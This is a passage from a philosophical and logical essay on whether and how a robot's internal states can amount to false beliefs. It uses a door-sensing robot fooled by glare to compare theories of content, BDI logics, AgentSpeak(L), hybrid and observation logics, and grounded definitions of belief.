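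Accidental duplicates of people are a harder case than accidental duplicates of robots. If Swampman has the same conscious experiences as Davidson, it will presumably seem to him that he sees something red, and it is hard to describe this without saying that he has a state about something red. We don't need to say this about an accidental copy of the door robot, and I don't think we lose much by denying that its readings are true or false. Production-line robots are not accidental duplicates anyway, because the factory copies each controller from an earlier one.

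### Success at a task

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, keeps a role for history, but the history can be much shorter. He starts from the idea that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. A system can succeed or fail only if it has a task. In Shea's account, a system has a task when it produces an outcome robustly, from various starting points and despite disturbances, and when evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised its tendency to do so. The system's internal states also have relations to the world that it can exploit, such as correlations. A correlation gives a state its content when it explains, in the right way, how the system performs its task.

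Shea illustrates this with a toy robot that moves along a line towards a power source. One register, r, correlates with the robot's position. A fixed value, t, correlates with the position of the power source. The robot computes the difference δ = t − r, which sets the speed of its wheels, and it stops when δ reaches zero. Suppose the power source is at position 10 and noise makes r too high by 3. The robot then stops at position 7, where r is 10 and δ is zero. It fails to recharge because r misrepresented the robot's position.

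The door robot's "open" reading correlates imperfectly with open doors and perfectly with "open or glare". If the robot's charger is in the next room, only the correlation with open doors explains how the robot reaches it, since glare never helped the robot through a door. The reading therefore means that the door is open, and when the robot hits a shut door in glare, its misrepresentation of the door as open explains the collision.

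Shea argues that this explanation adds something to a description of light, voltages and wheels. A robust system reaches the same distant outcome through many different inputs and movements, and a purely internal description misses what these have in common. He contrasts this with the firing pin of a rifle, where each movement of the trigger produces the same chain of events and talk of representation adds nothing. A door robot with one meter and one response is closer to the firing pin than is a robot that can also listen, feel its way and go round by another door.

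Shea also considers a robot that an earthquake assembles by chance in an engineer's workshop. At first nothing it does counts as success or failure, so its states have no content. Once it has reached a power source and recharged, that recharge helps to explain why it is still running, and not reaching one later counts as failure. Shea admits that he has to "bite the bullet" and accept that the robot represents nothing in its first moments, but this is easier to accept than the view that such a system could learn about its surroundings for years without representing anything.

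His theory is probably the best fit for the door sensor, but he deliberately sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, and he says "I don't know" about whether his framework extends to them. Conscious deliberation, inferences between concepts and the social use of words may all help determine what a person believes. So a state is not a belief about the door just because it can be false about the door.

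### Beliefs as tools of prediction

Dennett treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. He does not look for a relation between an inner state and the door. He holds that beliefs are objective, but that we can discern them only by adopting this strategy and confirm them only by its success. McCarthy takes a similar view of machines. *Agents as Intentional Systems* quotes his remark that ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for machines whose structure we know only partly. If someone holds an ice pack against a thermostat in a warm room, we can say that the thermostat falsely believes the room is cold, and correctly predict that it will turn on the heating.

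According to Jago's *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, one problem with Dennett's method is that it makes false belief hard to explain. When there is glare and the door is shut, the robot ought to believe that the door is shut, if we go by the facts. If we go by its evidence, a rational agent that understood the meter would believe only that the door is open or there is glare. We couldn't predict from either belief that the robot will drive into the door.

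Stephen Stich raised a related objection, using the example of a newspaper vendor who gives a customer the wrong change. Dennett replied that beliefs and desires shouldn't be expected to explain a momentary slip, so we need not look for a false belief behind it. That is reasonable for the vendor, but the robot makes its mistake every time there is glare. Dennett could say that we should ascribe the belief "the door is open" because it gives the right prediction. This works, but we choose that belief because we already know how the meter drives the wheels, and we no longer ask what the robot ought to believe.

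Jago also objects that Dennett's method, like possible-worlds logics, treats agents as perfect reasoners, a problem known as logical omniscience. Dennett recommends starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards, but Jago argues that nobody has shown how to do this. One candidate is Hintikka's measure of logical competence. An agent with competence d recognises every valid sentence in which quantifiers such as "every" and "some" are nested at most d deep, but it may be wrong about sentences with deeper nesting. Even a weak agent would then believe every truth of propositional logic, however long, because such sentences contain no quantifiers. A single number also cannot describe the competence of a mathematician who has worked on one theorem for months and knows far less about other fields.

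Jago argues that we should not ascribe a belief to an agent whose cognitive limitations would prevent it from assenting to that belief. An agent believes at least what it has judged to be true, and at most what those judgements commit it to. Between these limits, he suggests counting roughly what the agent could work out within a given amount of time or memory. This gives the right result for the robot at the keypad, which has no belief about what the code is because it cannot work it out. It does not help with the glare case, because a robot that knows nothing about glare would make the same mistake however long it had to think.

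### Knowing that one may be wrong

Davidson set a much higher standard for belief. According to Butterfill, he held that someone cannot believe something without knowing that it may be true or false, and in particular that they may be wrong about it. The simple door robot fails this test because it has a reading and a response to it, but no state that represents the possibility that the reading is false.

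It is less clear what would pass. We could give the robot a second variable, for the door itself, and a routine that checks the door by touch when this variable disagrees with the one for the meter. The robot would then correct its errors, and a designer would say that it allows for glare. Davidson could reply that the robot can correct a variable without understanding that it was false, much as a thermostat can switch itself off without understanding that the room was cold.

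The main reason to resist Davidson's requirement is that it seems to exclude many animals. Jago mentions the suggestion that a chicken can believe that going to the farmer gets it fed, although it has never judged or assented to this. If so, a creature can have false beliefs without any idea of falsehood, as the chicken does on a day when the farmer brings no food. Dennett goes further and holds that a creature without any concepts can be aware of another's beliefs, by being sensitive to them in practical ways such as deception. Butterfill suggests that Davidson and Dennett are describing different abilities. One can keep track of what others believe and how they will act without understanding what makes a belief false, but one needs that understanding to explain why their beliefs justify their actions.

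The disagreement matters more for what we call the robot's state than for whether that state can be wrong. Davidson's requirement concerns the whole agent, and adding it would not determine whether the reading is about doors or light.

### Where an artefact gets its functions

Several of these theories need the robot's sensor to have a function, and an artefact can get a function from its design, its training or its use. Suppose an engineer designs the meter to detect open doors. She then trains the controller with a program that, by an oversight, rewards the robot whenever it heads towards bright light. Years later, a caretaker parks the robot beside a permanently locked door and connects the unchanged meter to the blinds, so that they close whenever the meter reads "open".

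| Source of the function | What the reading "open" is for | With glare and the door shut |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's intention | Detecting an open door | False |
| The training process | Detecting bright light | True |
| Present use | Detecting glare | True |

The designer's intention is the most natural source of an ordinary instrument's function. Shea accepts that deliberate design can create tasks, and gives the example of using a glow worm as a switch that turns on the heating after dark. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of how states first come to be about things cannot rely on functions that depend on someone's thoughts. If a sensor is about doors only because its engineer was thinking of doors, it gets its content from the engineer's thoughts.

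Training looks more promising because feedback can preserve a response whatever the trainer had in mind. Shea's example is a child who learns to clap because it makes a parent smile. Clapping then has the function of making the parent smile, whether or not evolution ever favoured it. This also partly answers Fodor's complaint about the teacher's intentions. The engineer intended to train a door detector, but her reward program favoured a light detector, and the program's rewards shaped the controller. The drawback is that the content may not be what anyone intended. If doors and bright light always went together in training, the rewards alone may not determine which of them the controller represents. Martínez (2025) notes in *Mental Representation* that cognitive scientists posit representations in artificial systems, as well as in people and animals, to explain how they perform tasks. The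 same choice therefore arises for trained networks, including language models.

Present use can mean the caretaker's use, but then the content again comes from a person. It can also mean the robot's own use, as when it reads the meter, reaches its charger and so keeps running. The robot's own use does not depend on anyone's intentions, but it does require some recent history of success. Two robots could therefore run the same program, be in the same current state and face the same shut door, and only the one with that history would be wrong about the door.

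## Why logics of belief, desire and intention float free of programs

Theories of content are meant to explain why a robot's state means that a door is open. Logicians who design agents usually assume instead that an agent has beliefs and desires with contents, and work out how these should fit together if the agent is rational. Their best-known results are the BDI logics, which have separate operators for belief, desire and intention.

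The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that belief and desire alone cannot explain how people with limited time make decisions. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) describes intentions in his theory as desires to which the agent is committed. Someone who intends to lecture in Amsterdam tomorrow cancels other plans and packs her laptop. Once she has decided to drive, she has no reason to look at train timetables. She drops an intention if she has achieved it, believes she can't achieve it, or gives up a further intention that it served.

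### Three relations over branching time

Rao and Georgeff (1995) complained in *BDI Agents* that formal theories of rational agents and working agent programs had developed "with little or no connection between them". Their own 1991 logic illustrates the problem.

In this logic, a possible world is a tree of moments. Each moment has one past but may have several futures, which represent the agent's options. A path through the tree is one complete future. The formula optional(φ) is true at a moment if φ holds on at least one path from there, and inevitable(φ) is true if φ holds on all of them.

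A model has three accessibility relations, B for belief, G for goals and I for intentions. Each relation links a world w at a time t to a set of worlds, written B(w,t), G(w,t) or I(w,t). Then:

- *The agent believes p at w and t if and only if p is true at t in every world in B(w,t).*
- *The agent has the goal p at w and t if and only if p is true at t in every world in G(w,t).*
- *The agent intends p at w and t if and only if p is true at t in every world in I(w,t).*

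Goals represent desires here, though a later version of the logic uses a desire operator instead. Belief obeys the system KD45, so an agent's beliefs are consistent and it has correct beliefs about what it does and doesn't believe. Goals and intentions only have to be consistent.

For every world in B(w,t), there must also be a world in G(w,t) that is the same tree, possibly with some paths cut off. The same condition holds between G and I. For example, if the robot believes it can either drive through the door or wait, the corresponding goal tree might keep only the path on which it drives through.

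It follows that the agent believes it can achieve its goals:

1. Suppose the robot has the goal that getting through the door be an option, and take any tree in B(w,t).
2. Some tree in G(w,t) contains only paths from that tree.
3. Because of the robot's goal, at least one path in the goal tree leads through the door.
4. That path also belongs to the belief tree, so getting through is an option there too.

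Since this holds for every belief tree, the robot believes it can get through. The argument doesn't work for inevitable(φ), because the belief tree may contain paths that the goal tree lacks. This seems right, since a robot can aim to make success certain without believing that success is already certain.

Logicians call this condition strong realism, but they disagree about what realism requires. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who formalised Bratman's theory at about the same time, require every world the agent prefers to be one it believes possible. In their logic, an agent therefore prefers whatever it believes, so a robot that believes it is raining also prefers that it is raining. Meyer and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to different models of time. Cohen and Levesque assume that there is a single real future and that the agent is unsure which one it is. Sadek's weaker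 condition requires only that the preferred and believed worlds overlap, so an agent cannot believe p while preferring that p be false.

These are sensible proposals about rational agents in general. But we can't tell which of them a particular robot satisfies without knowing which worlds its relations link.

### One program under two models

The door robot's controller stores the latest reading and has a rule that drives the robot forward when the reading is "open". Two modellers, Carol and Dan, each describe this controller in BDI logic. The table gives their models for a moment when the robot has just read "open".

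| | Carol's model | Dan's model |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds linked by B | All trees in which the door is open | All trees in which the door is open or there is glare |
| Worlds linked by G and I | The same trees, cut down to the paths into the next room | The same trees, cut down to the paths up to the doorway |
| What the robot believes | The door is open | The door is open or there is glare |
| What the robot wants and intends | To be in the next room | To be at the doorway |

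Both models satisfy every condition of Rao and Georgeff's logic described above, and both modellers predict that the robot will drive forward. When glare causes the reading in front of a shut door, Carol thinks the robot has a false belief and Dan thinks it has a true one. Inspecting the controller won't settle who is right, because it contains a reading, a rule and a command to the motors, but no worlds or links between them.

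The conditions do exclude some combinations of beliefs and goals. Dan cannot keep his account of the robot's beliefs and adopt Carol's account of its goals. In one of his belief trees the door is shut, so there is no path into the next room, and under strong realism the robot cannot have a goal that it does not believe it can achieve. But the conditions only restrict which beliefs can go with which goals, and neither modeller has to change anything in response to a fact about the program.

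Shea's theory would favour Carol if the robot's charger is in the next room and getting there has kept the robot running. That verdict may be correct, but it depends on the robot's history of success, which a BDI model does not include, so Carol would have to appeal to facts outside the logic.

### What a grounded theory needs

Wooldridge's requirement of computational grounding rules out this freedom. In effect, there must be a rule that takes a program and returns a model of the logic, including its accessibility relations. Knowledge defined by sameness of local state has such a rule, and so does VSK logic. Rao and Georgeff's semantics has no such rule for B, G or I.

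Suppose a designer specifies that a robot must never intend to go through a door it believes is shut. She can't test her program against this rule until someone determines which of the program's states count as believing and intending. According to the section *Wooldridge* in the 1994 survey of agent theories, Wooldridge's 1992 thesis interpreted logics of belief and time using the histories that a multi-agent system produces as it runs. So belief operators can have a semantics based on execution.

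A specification ought to leave the program open, just as a specification for a bridge can require it to carry forty tonnes without mentioning steel or concrete. But an engineer can load the finished bridge and see whether it holds. The designer has no comparable test for her requirement, however much she knows about the finished robot.

### Starting from the interpreter

Rao (1996), in *AgentSpeak(L)*, described the gap as a missing correspondence between the model theory (worlds and relations), the proof theory (axioms and rules of inference) and the interpreter that runs an agent. Logicians could prove that their axioms fitted their models, and programmers had working interpreters in which beliefs, goals and intentions were data structures, notably for the Procedural Reasoning System that Georgeff and Amy Lansky introduced in 1987. Nobody had shown that what these interpreters did matched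 the logic.

Rao therefore began with a working system and simplified it into a small programming language, AgentSpeak(L). An agent in this language has a set of stored facts, such as open(door), which are its beliefs. It also has a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a context that must hold before the agent can use the plan, and a body. The door robot could have this plan:

- Trigger: the robot acquires the goal of being in the next room.
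- Context: the stored facts include open(door).
- Body: drive forward.

The interpreter then repeats the following cycle:

1. It records changes in the stored facts and new goals as events.
2. It selects an event and finds the plans whose trigger matches the event and whose context holds.
3. It selects one of these plans and adds it to the agent's intentions, which are stacks of partly completed plans.
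4. It selects an intention and carries out the next step, which may be an action, a test of the stored facts, or a further goal.

Rao gives formal rules for these steps, so proving something about an agent means deriving what the interpreter can do. This answers the question Carol and Dan disagreed on, at least in one sense. The robot believes the door is open if open(door) is among its stored facts, and it intends to drive forward if that step is in one of its stacks.

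AgentSpeak(L) gives up most of what the BEL and GOAL operators were for. It has neither these operators nor possible worlds, so it has no formula for an agent's belief about another agent's belief. An agent can also store both open(door) and shut(door), whereas axiom D rules out contradictory beliefs in BDI logic. But an agent that believes only what it stores, or can match against what it stores, escapes logical omniscience.

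Desires lose more than beliefs do, because a goal exists in the language as an event or a step in a plan, and the interpreter treats it as achieved when the plan for it finishes. If the command to drive forward finishes while the robot is pressed against a shut door, the robot no longer has the goal of being in the next room. A person who wanted to be in the next room would still want it in that situation.

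AgentSpeak(L) also leaves the contents of the stored facts to the programmer. If she replaces open(door) with g17 everywhere, in the plans and in the routine that handles the sensor, the robot behaves exactly as before. The language achieves computational grounding because "believes" corresponds to something in the program, but explaining what g17 is about remains a problem of symbol grounding.

### An eagle in identical caves

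In *Expectation Reasoning Using Regret and Disappointment*, Trân, Harland and Hamilton (2004) use a logic of observation and expectation that they had developed to replace BDI logic in response to the grounding problem. They attributed the problem to the modal language, whereas other researchers had usually attributed it to the obscure nature of mental states. They argued that a modal formula cannot refer to a particular state of the world, which prevents an agent from reasoning about how its attitudes are connected to the world.

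Their example is an eagle in a cave with a passage that leads to a cave that looks exactly the same, as does the next passage, and so on. The caves may form an endless chain, c₀ → c₁ → c₂ → …, in which the eagle never visits the same cave twice, or there may be only one cave, whose passage leads back into it.

The two models are bisimilar, which means roughly that each can imitate the other step by step. More exactly, a bisimulation is a non-empty set of links between the worlds of one model and the worlds of another. Whenever it links w to w′, three conditions hold:

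1. The same basic propositions are true at w and w′.
2. If v is accessible from w, then some v′ is accessible from w′, and the bisimulation links v to v′.
3. If v′ is accessible from w′, then some v is accessible from w, and the bisimulation links v to v′.

If a logic has several accessibility relations, the last two conditions must hold for each relation. We can show that the caves are bisimilar by linking every cave in the chain to the single cave in the loop. All the caves look the same, so the same basic propositions are true in them. Every move along the chain corresponds to a trip round the loop, and vice versa.

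Linked worlds satisfy the same modal formulas. The only difficult case in the proof is □p. If □p is false at w, then p is false at some accessible v. By condition 2, some v′ linked to v is accessible from w′. Since p is also false at v′, □p is false at w′. Condition 3 gives the same result in the other direction. So no modal formula, however long, is true of an eagle in the chain and false of an eagle in the loop.

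On this diagnosis, a specification language must be able to refer to individual states of the world and express how an agent's attitudes are connected to those states. The proposed remedy was hybrid logic, which extends modal logic with names for worlds. A name i, called a nominal, is a proposition that is true at exactly one world, and @ᵢp means that p is true at the world named i. The formula ◇p means that p is true at some accessible world. If i names the cave where the eagle starts, then @ᵢ◇i means that this cave has a passage to itself, which is true in the loop and false in the chain.

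### Whether names help

An ordinary modal specification may lose nothing by treating the chain and the loop alike. Computer scientists often treat bisimilar processes as behaving in the same way, and a specification of behaviour should accept both the chain and the loop. An engineer building one of them will prefer the loop because it needs only one state.

If the eagle can leave food behind, the difference between the loop and the chain may matter, because the eagle will find the food again only in the loop. The model should then include the food. The formula "if the eagle leaves food here and moves on, there is food where it arrives" is true in the loop and false in the chain. It needs no names, and the enlarged models are no longer bisimilar. The fault was in the original model, which left out something the eagle could do. An ordinary modal language still cannot count caves that the eagle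 could never tell apart, but their number makes no difference to how the eagle should behave.

Names also fail to fix the structure of a model unless every world has a name. Suppose i names c₀ and no other cave has a name. Compare the endless chain with a model in which c₀ leads to a second cave that leads back to itself. We can link c₀ to c₀ and all the later caves in the chain to the second cave. This link satisfies the three conditions, even if we count i as a basic proposition, and the @ operator cannot tell the models apart either. If every world has a name, the language can state which names refer to the same world, which worlds are accessible from which, and what is true in each. Any two such models that satisfy the same formulas are exact copies. But the chain would need infinitely many names, and a model for a robot with a camera would need a name for each state of the robot's surroundings.

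Some hybrid languages don't need a permanent stock of names for worlds, because they have an operator that means "call the present world x". With it, we can say that some world accessible from the present one is also accessible from itself. This helps a logician describe the worlds and how they are connected, but we still have to find out which description is true.

The eagle can't tell by looking whether it has seen one cave or two. *Reasoning about Changes of Observational Power in Logics of Knowledge and Time* (Barrière, Maubert and colleagues, 2019) explains that in logics of knowledge and time, an agent's view of a state is an observation of that state. Caves that look alike therefore give the eagle the same view, even if the logician names them differently. With memory, the eagle can invent names such as "the cave I reached after three flights". This is the cave where it started if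 the caves form a loop, but a different one if they form a chain. The eagle then has two names but still can't tell whether they refer to one cave or two.

The eagle could also learn to recognise a cave by scratching its wall, or by getting better eyesight and noticing a crack that only that cave has. But an ordinary proposition can express the fact that a cave has a scratch or a crack. Observation can supply names only for places that differ observably, and a modal language can usually distinguish those places already. Only the theorist can name places that do not differ.

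The most serious objection is that names don't address the problem Wooldridge raised. Carol and Dan could name every tree in their models and state exactly which trees B, G and I link, but they would still disagree, and the controller would still not determine who was right. Fagin and colleagues' logic of knowledge uses an ordinary modal language without names, yet it is computationally grounded because its accessibility relation comes from the program. The inability to name worlds does limit modal languages, but it can hardly be the root of the grounding problem.

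### Observation and expectation

The more promising part of the proposal is its choice of basic attitudes for a logic of agents. Trân and his co-authors replace belief and desire with observation, which they call "the only connection between mind and worlds", and expectation, the mental state associated with observations.

This suits a program well, because the door robot can store the reading it expects from its bumper after driving forward and compare it with the reading that arrives. If it expected no collision and the bumper registers one, the robot can detect the error without anyone interpreting a word like "door". In their 2004 paper, Trân and colleagues add regret and disappointment, which economists had studied with utility theory, to help an agent deal with unexpected events. In economics, disappointment comes from a result worse than expected, and regret from learning that another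 choice would have turned out better. A robot that hits a shut door has grounds for disappointment, but it has grounds for regret only if it also has an expectation about what its sensors would have read had it tried another door.

Public observation logic is a later and more developed logic of expectations and observations. Van Ditmarsch, Ghosh and colleagues introduced its models in 2014 to study agents who understand a protocol to different degrees. Each world in a model has a set of observation sequences one could expect there. As observations come in, the agents delete the worlds where the sequence so far could not have occurred. An agent knows whatever is true in all the remaining worlds that it cannot tell apart from the actual one.

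Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, in *On Verifying Expectations and Observations of Intelligent Agents*, give the example of a motorist who may or may not have crossed from Switzerland into France. In France, they suppose, traffic lights go from green to amber to red and back to green, while in Switzerland amber also comes between red and green. After seeing green, amber and red, the motorist still does not know which country she is in, but if the next light is green, she knows that she is in France.

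They write the French sequence as (g\*ar\*)\* and the Swiss one as (g\*ar\*a)\*, where an asterisk means "any number of times, including none". They also remark that the motorist could tell from the Swiss sequence that she is not in France. Their formula for France doesn't support this, because it allows a cycle that consists only of amber. Green, amber, red, amber, green therefore also fits France, as a full cycle followed by an amber-only one before the next green. With these expressions she can learn that she is in France but never that she isn't. The modeller can fix this by requiring at least one green and one red in each cycle.

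In another of their examples, two agents watch a farming drone. The drone moves up and right if it is looking for water, and down and left if it is looking for power, with at most one wrong move in either case. It may instead be patrolling in clockwise squares. One agent considers all three possibilities, while the other knows the drone is not patrolling. If the drone moves right three times, the better-informed agent knows it is looking for water. The less-informed agent does not, since a patrol could begin this way. If the drone moves right and then up, both agents know it is looking for water, because a clockwise patrol would have turned down.

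Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that agents could learn such patterns by observing the drone on earlier occasions, or compute them by planning. Either way, the expectations would come from something the agents do, unlike the relations of BDI logic. A computer can also check claims about what the agents will know. Checking whether a formula is true in a given model is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. If the formula mentions only fixed sequences of observations, the check takes polynomial time. *Reasoning about Knowledge on Regular Expressions Is 2EXPTIME-complete* (Ghosh, Ghosh and Schwarzentruber, 2025) indicates that reasoning without a given model is much harder.

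One limit of this approach is that the eagle can never learn from observation whether the caves form a chain or a loop. It expects an endless series of identical caves in both cases, so no sequence of observations deletes either possibility. Another limit is that public observation logic describes what an agent knows after an observation only if the observation fits what one could expect in the actual world. Suppose the modeller forgets glare and gives the shut door only the expectation "shut". If glare then makes the robot read the shut door as "open", the robot deletes the actual world and keeps the one with the open door. The logic has no truth clause for what the robot now believes at the deleted world, even though we would want to say that it believes something false there.

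### Attitudes computed from local states

In *Computationally Grounded Model of BDI-Agents*, Su, Sattar and colleagues (2005) present OBDI, a logic in which an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and changes in them, depend on its observations. They identify these observations with the agent's local states and use interpreted systems as the logic's models, in which a computer can check whether a formula holds.

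Making the attitudes depend only on the agent's local state improves on Rao and Georgeff's semantics, which allows an agent to have different beliefs in two situations even if everything recorded inside it is the same. A designer can then test the requirement that the robot never intend to go through a door it believes is shut. For each attitude, she assigns a set of worlds or runs to each local state, and then has a computer check every state the program can reach.

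But the designer still has to choose what to assign. Carol assigns the open-door trees to any local state with the reading "open", and Dan assigns the same states the trees with an open door or glare. Both assignments depend only on the local state, so a model checker will accept either one and compute its consequences correctly. Dan's choice follows from the definition of knowledge, because it includes every world in which the robot could have that reading. Carol's choice leaves out the shut door with glare, which makes false belief possible, and she needs a reason for the omission.

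## Defining beliefs that can be false in a grounded model

Carol could defend her choice by saying that the robot takes the absence of glare for granted. Moses and Shoham (1993), in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*, build a definition of belief on this kind of idea. A well-known slogan describes knowledge as justified true belief, so that belief comes first and knowledge needs something extra. They reverse the order and treat belief as knowledge relative to an assumption. With K for "the agent knows that" and α for the assumption, the simplest version is:

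*The agent believes p if and only if K(α → p).*

If K stands for knowledge defined by sameness of local state, we can find the agent's beliefs by listing the global states in which it has its present local state and crossing out those where α is false. The agent believes whatever is true in all the remaining states.

Suppose the assumption α is "there is no glare". Three worlds produce the reading "open", and two of them have glare. Ruling those two out leaves one world, in which the door is open, so a robot with this reading believes that the door is open. The robot has the same local state in all three worlds, so it has the same belief when the door is shut and there is glare, and the belief is then false. The robot knows only that the door is open if there is no glare, which is true even in that world. A belief of this kind can be false only when the assumption is false, because the believed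 proposition p follows from α together with what the agent knows.

The simplest version fails when the agent knows that α is false. A conditional with a false antecedent is true, so K(α → p) then holds for every p. An extra clause can prevent this in either of two ways:

| Definition of "the agent believes p" | What the agent believes if it knows that α is false |
|---|---|
| K(α → p) | Everything, including contradictions |
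| K(α → p), and if K¬α then Kp | Only what it knows |
| K(α → p), and not K¬α | Nothing |

Suppose the robot remembers reading "shut", now reads "open", and the door cannot have moved. It knows that the door is shut and that there is glare. On the simplest definition, it believes every proposition, including that the door is open and that it is shut. If belief falls back on knowledge, the robot correctly believes that the door is shut. On the definition in the last row, it believes nothing, even though it knows that the door is shut.

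Falling back on knowledge seems the best of these, but in all three versions the robot believes its own assumption until it learns that the assumption is false, because K(α → α) is always true. A controller that stores a single reading would then believe that there is no glare, although nothing in it relates to glare. Carol could choose a weaker assumption, that the door is not shut while there is glare. This rules out only one of the three worlds, and the robot believes that the door is open without believing anything about glare. Dan could choose an assumption that is true in every world, which makes belief the same as knowledge. All these choices fit what the robot does, and the controller contains no assumption to compare them with.

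A designer can build an assumption into the robot by giving it a rule. *Defeasible Reasoning* describes the philosopher John Pollock's proposal that an object's looking red to me is a defeasible reason for me to believe that it is red. A robot could have a similar rule for doors, and withdraw its conclusion when a second sensor detects glare. Lin and Shoham, in *A logic of knowledge and justified assumptions*, cover a family of such rules, including those of default logic. A default rule for the robot might be to conclude that the door is open if the meter reads "open" and nothing the robot has concluded implies glare. An engineer could point to the assumption in a program that ran this rule, but not in the simple door robot, which goes straight from the reading to the motors.

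### The most plausible states

In the 1990s Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern developed a more flexible account, which adds an ordering of plausibility to an interpreted system. They order whole runs, so that an agent's beliefs can change as a run unfolds, but the door example needs only its four worlds. When there are finitely many states to compare, the definition comes to this:

*The agent believes p if and only if p is true in all the most plausible states among those in which it has its present local state.*

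Suppose a modeller ranks the two worlds without glare as most plausible, then glare with a shut door, and last glare with an open door, because people in this building usually shut the door when the sun comes in. When the sensor reads "open", the most plausible compatible world has an open door and no glare, so the robot believes that the door is open. If we add a second sensor and it detects glare, the robot believes instead that the door is shut. If the model had used only the assumption "no glare" instead of a ranking, the robot would have fallen back on its knowledge and had no belief about whether the door was open.

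An assumption is a plausibility ordering with two ranks, with the states where it is true ranked above the rest. If an agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible states it considers possible, this ordering gives exactly the definition that falls back on knowledge. Knowledge entails belief with any number of ranks, and belief also satisfies KD45 if the ordering depends only on the agent's local state.

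The ordering is as hard to find in the controller as the assumption was. Dan can rank all the worlds equally and get his disjunctive belief back. An engineer who gives worlds with glare a low rank is in effect listing the sensor's normal conditions, which Stampe's theory of content also needed and had trouble justifying. She could instead rank the worlds by how often each occurs in the building, but then moving the same controller to a sunnier building would immediately change its beliefs.

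### When the percept differs from the scene

In these two constructions, false beliefs come from ignoring some of the states consistent with the agent's local state. Su, Sattar and colleagues, who also developed OBDI, took another approach in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2005). They started from VSK logic but allowed the agent's sensors to become inaccurate without the agent noticing.

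They divide the environment into a visible part and an invisible part. The agent's internal state contains a percept, which is one possible visible part and may differ from the actual one. It also contains a plausible set, which lists the invisible parts that the agent considers possible and may depend on outside sources of information. Then:

- *The agent knows p if and only if p is true in every state with the actual visible part.*
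- *The agent is certain of p if and only if p is true in every state whose visible part matches its percept.*
- *The agent believes p if and only if p is true in every state whose visible part matches its percept and whose invisible part is in its plausible set.*

For the door robot, we can take the visible part to be the light reaching the meter (dark, daylight or dazzling) and the invisible part to be the door's position. We also take the reading "open" to give the robot the percept "daylight" and the reading "shut" to give it "dark".

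| World | Visible part | Percept | The robot knows | The robot is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open, no glare | Daylight | Daylight | The door is open and there is no glare | The door is open and there is no glare |
| Door open, glare | Dazzling | Daylight | There is glare | The door is open and there is no glare |
| Door shut, glare | Dazzling | Daylight | There is glare | The door is open and there is no glare |
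| Door shut, no glare | Dark | Dark | The door is shut and there is no glare | The door is shut and there is no glare |

The robot can believe something without being certain of it. Suppose the invisible part also includes whether anybody is in the next room, and a caretaker tells the robot that the room is empty. The robot then removes the possibilities in which the room is occupied from its plausible set. It believes that the room is empty but isn't certain, because its percept is still compatible with an occupied room.

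In the two worlds with glare, the robot "knows" that there is glare while being certain that there is none. This happens because knowledge in this logic depends only on the environment, so a robot with an unplugged meter would know just as much. Su and colleagues accept that this notion is external, in the sense that the agent could perceive what it knows if its sensors were good enough. They also match it with the visibility operator of VSK logic. Calling it visibility here too would be less confusing, since someone who knows that there is glare, in the ordinary sense, also believes it.

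The account of certainty works better. An agent that is certain of p is also certain that it knows p. This is a theorem because the states that match a percept all have the same visible part, so if p is true in all of them, p is also known in all of them. The robot in front of the shut door is therefore certain that it knows the door is open, which fairly describes someone completely fooled by an illusion. But this account makes doubt hard to represent. We cannot model a robot that suspects its meter is unreliable by giving it a percept spread over several visible parts, because the model allows only one visible part per percept.

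This restriction doesn't settle the argument between Carol and Dan. It rules out "daylight or dazzling" as a percept, but Dan can divide the visible parts differently and count all bright light as one part. The reading "open" then gives the percept "bright", and the robot is certain only that the door is open or there is glare. The modeller still decides which scene the percept is a percept of, even though the percept belongs to the robot's internal state.

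A different problem is that Su and colleagues' own example conflicts with their definition of belief. A robot moves around a grid of four squares, where only the upper right one is dirty. Its direction sensor is broken, so it can be in the upper left square and perceive itself to be in the lower right one. It also believes that both squares on the right are dirty. To represent this belief, the example gives the robot a plausible set that contains only "dirty". But no state of the system has dirt in the lower right square, so when the robot perceives itself to be there, no state matches both its percept and its plausible set. By the definition, it then believes every proposition, including that the square is clean. The paper also describes a robot with an empty plausible set as having no idea whether the square is dirty, and one with both possibilities in its set as having a contradictory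 belief, but the definition implies the reverse.

The mistake points to a limit that the other two constructions also have. An agent can be wrong about which state the system is in, but if it believes something that is false in every state, it believes everything. A modeller can make room for such false beliefs by adding states that never occur, such as one with dirt in the lower right square. But what an agent knows also depends on which states the model includes. With this state added, a robot that perceives its position correctly no longer knows that the square is clean.

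### Input that nothing has contradicted

Jonker, Treur and de Vries (2002), in *Temporal Analysis of the Dynamics of Beliefs, Desires, and Intentions*, define beliefs without looking inside the agent. An observer records the agent's inputs and outputs over time, and the record is called a trace. The inputs are observations and messages from other agents. Their simplest definition is:

*The agent believes p at a given time if and only if it has received the input that p, and has not received the input that not-p since.*

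If glare makes the meter deliver the input that the door is open, the robot has a false belief until another input corrects it. A belief can also become false without a faulty sensor, as when a robot correctly observes that the door is shut and drives away, and someone then opens it. The robot still believes that the door is shut, like Nagel's observer who misses the removal of the ball. To derive this continued belief from an assumption, we would need to assume that doors stay as they are when the robot leaves.

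The definition does not close beliefs under logical consequence, so it avoids logical omniscience. It also rules out believing both p and not-p. Jonker and colleagues prove this for agents whose inputs are correct, but it also holds for agents with bad sensors, because a later input cancels an earlier one that conflicts with it, and simultaneous conflicting inputs cancel each other.

In the formal definition, an input counts only at the moment it begins. Suppose a robot's camera is fixed on an open door and the robot receives one message that the door is shut. The robot then believes the message for as long as the camera keeps showing the open door, because the camera's observation began earlier. Jonker and colleagues allow more complicated definitions that account for how reliable each source is, and such a robot would need one.

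Jonker and colleagues define intentions and desires by what they lead to. An agent that intends an action and believes it has the opportunity must eventually perform it. Conversely, an agent that performs an action must already have had that intention and belief. Similarly, a desire, together with a belief in some additional reason, leads to an intention, and every intention comes from a desire. They note that one can drop the converse conditions to allow for unintended actions and undesired intentions.

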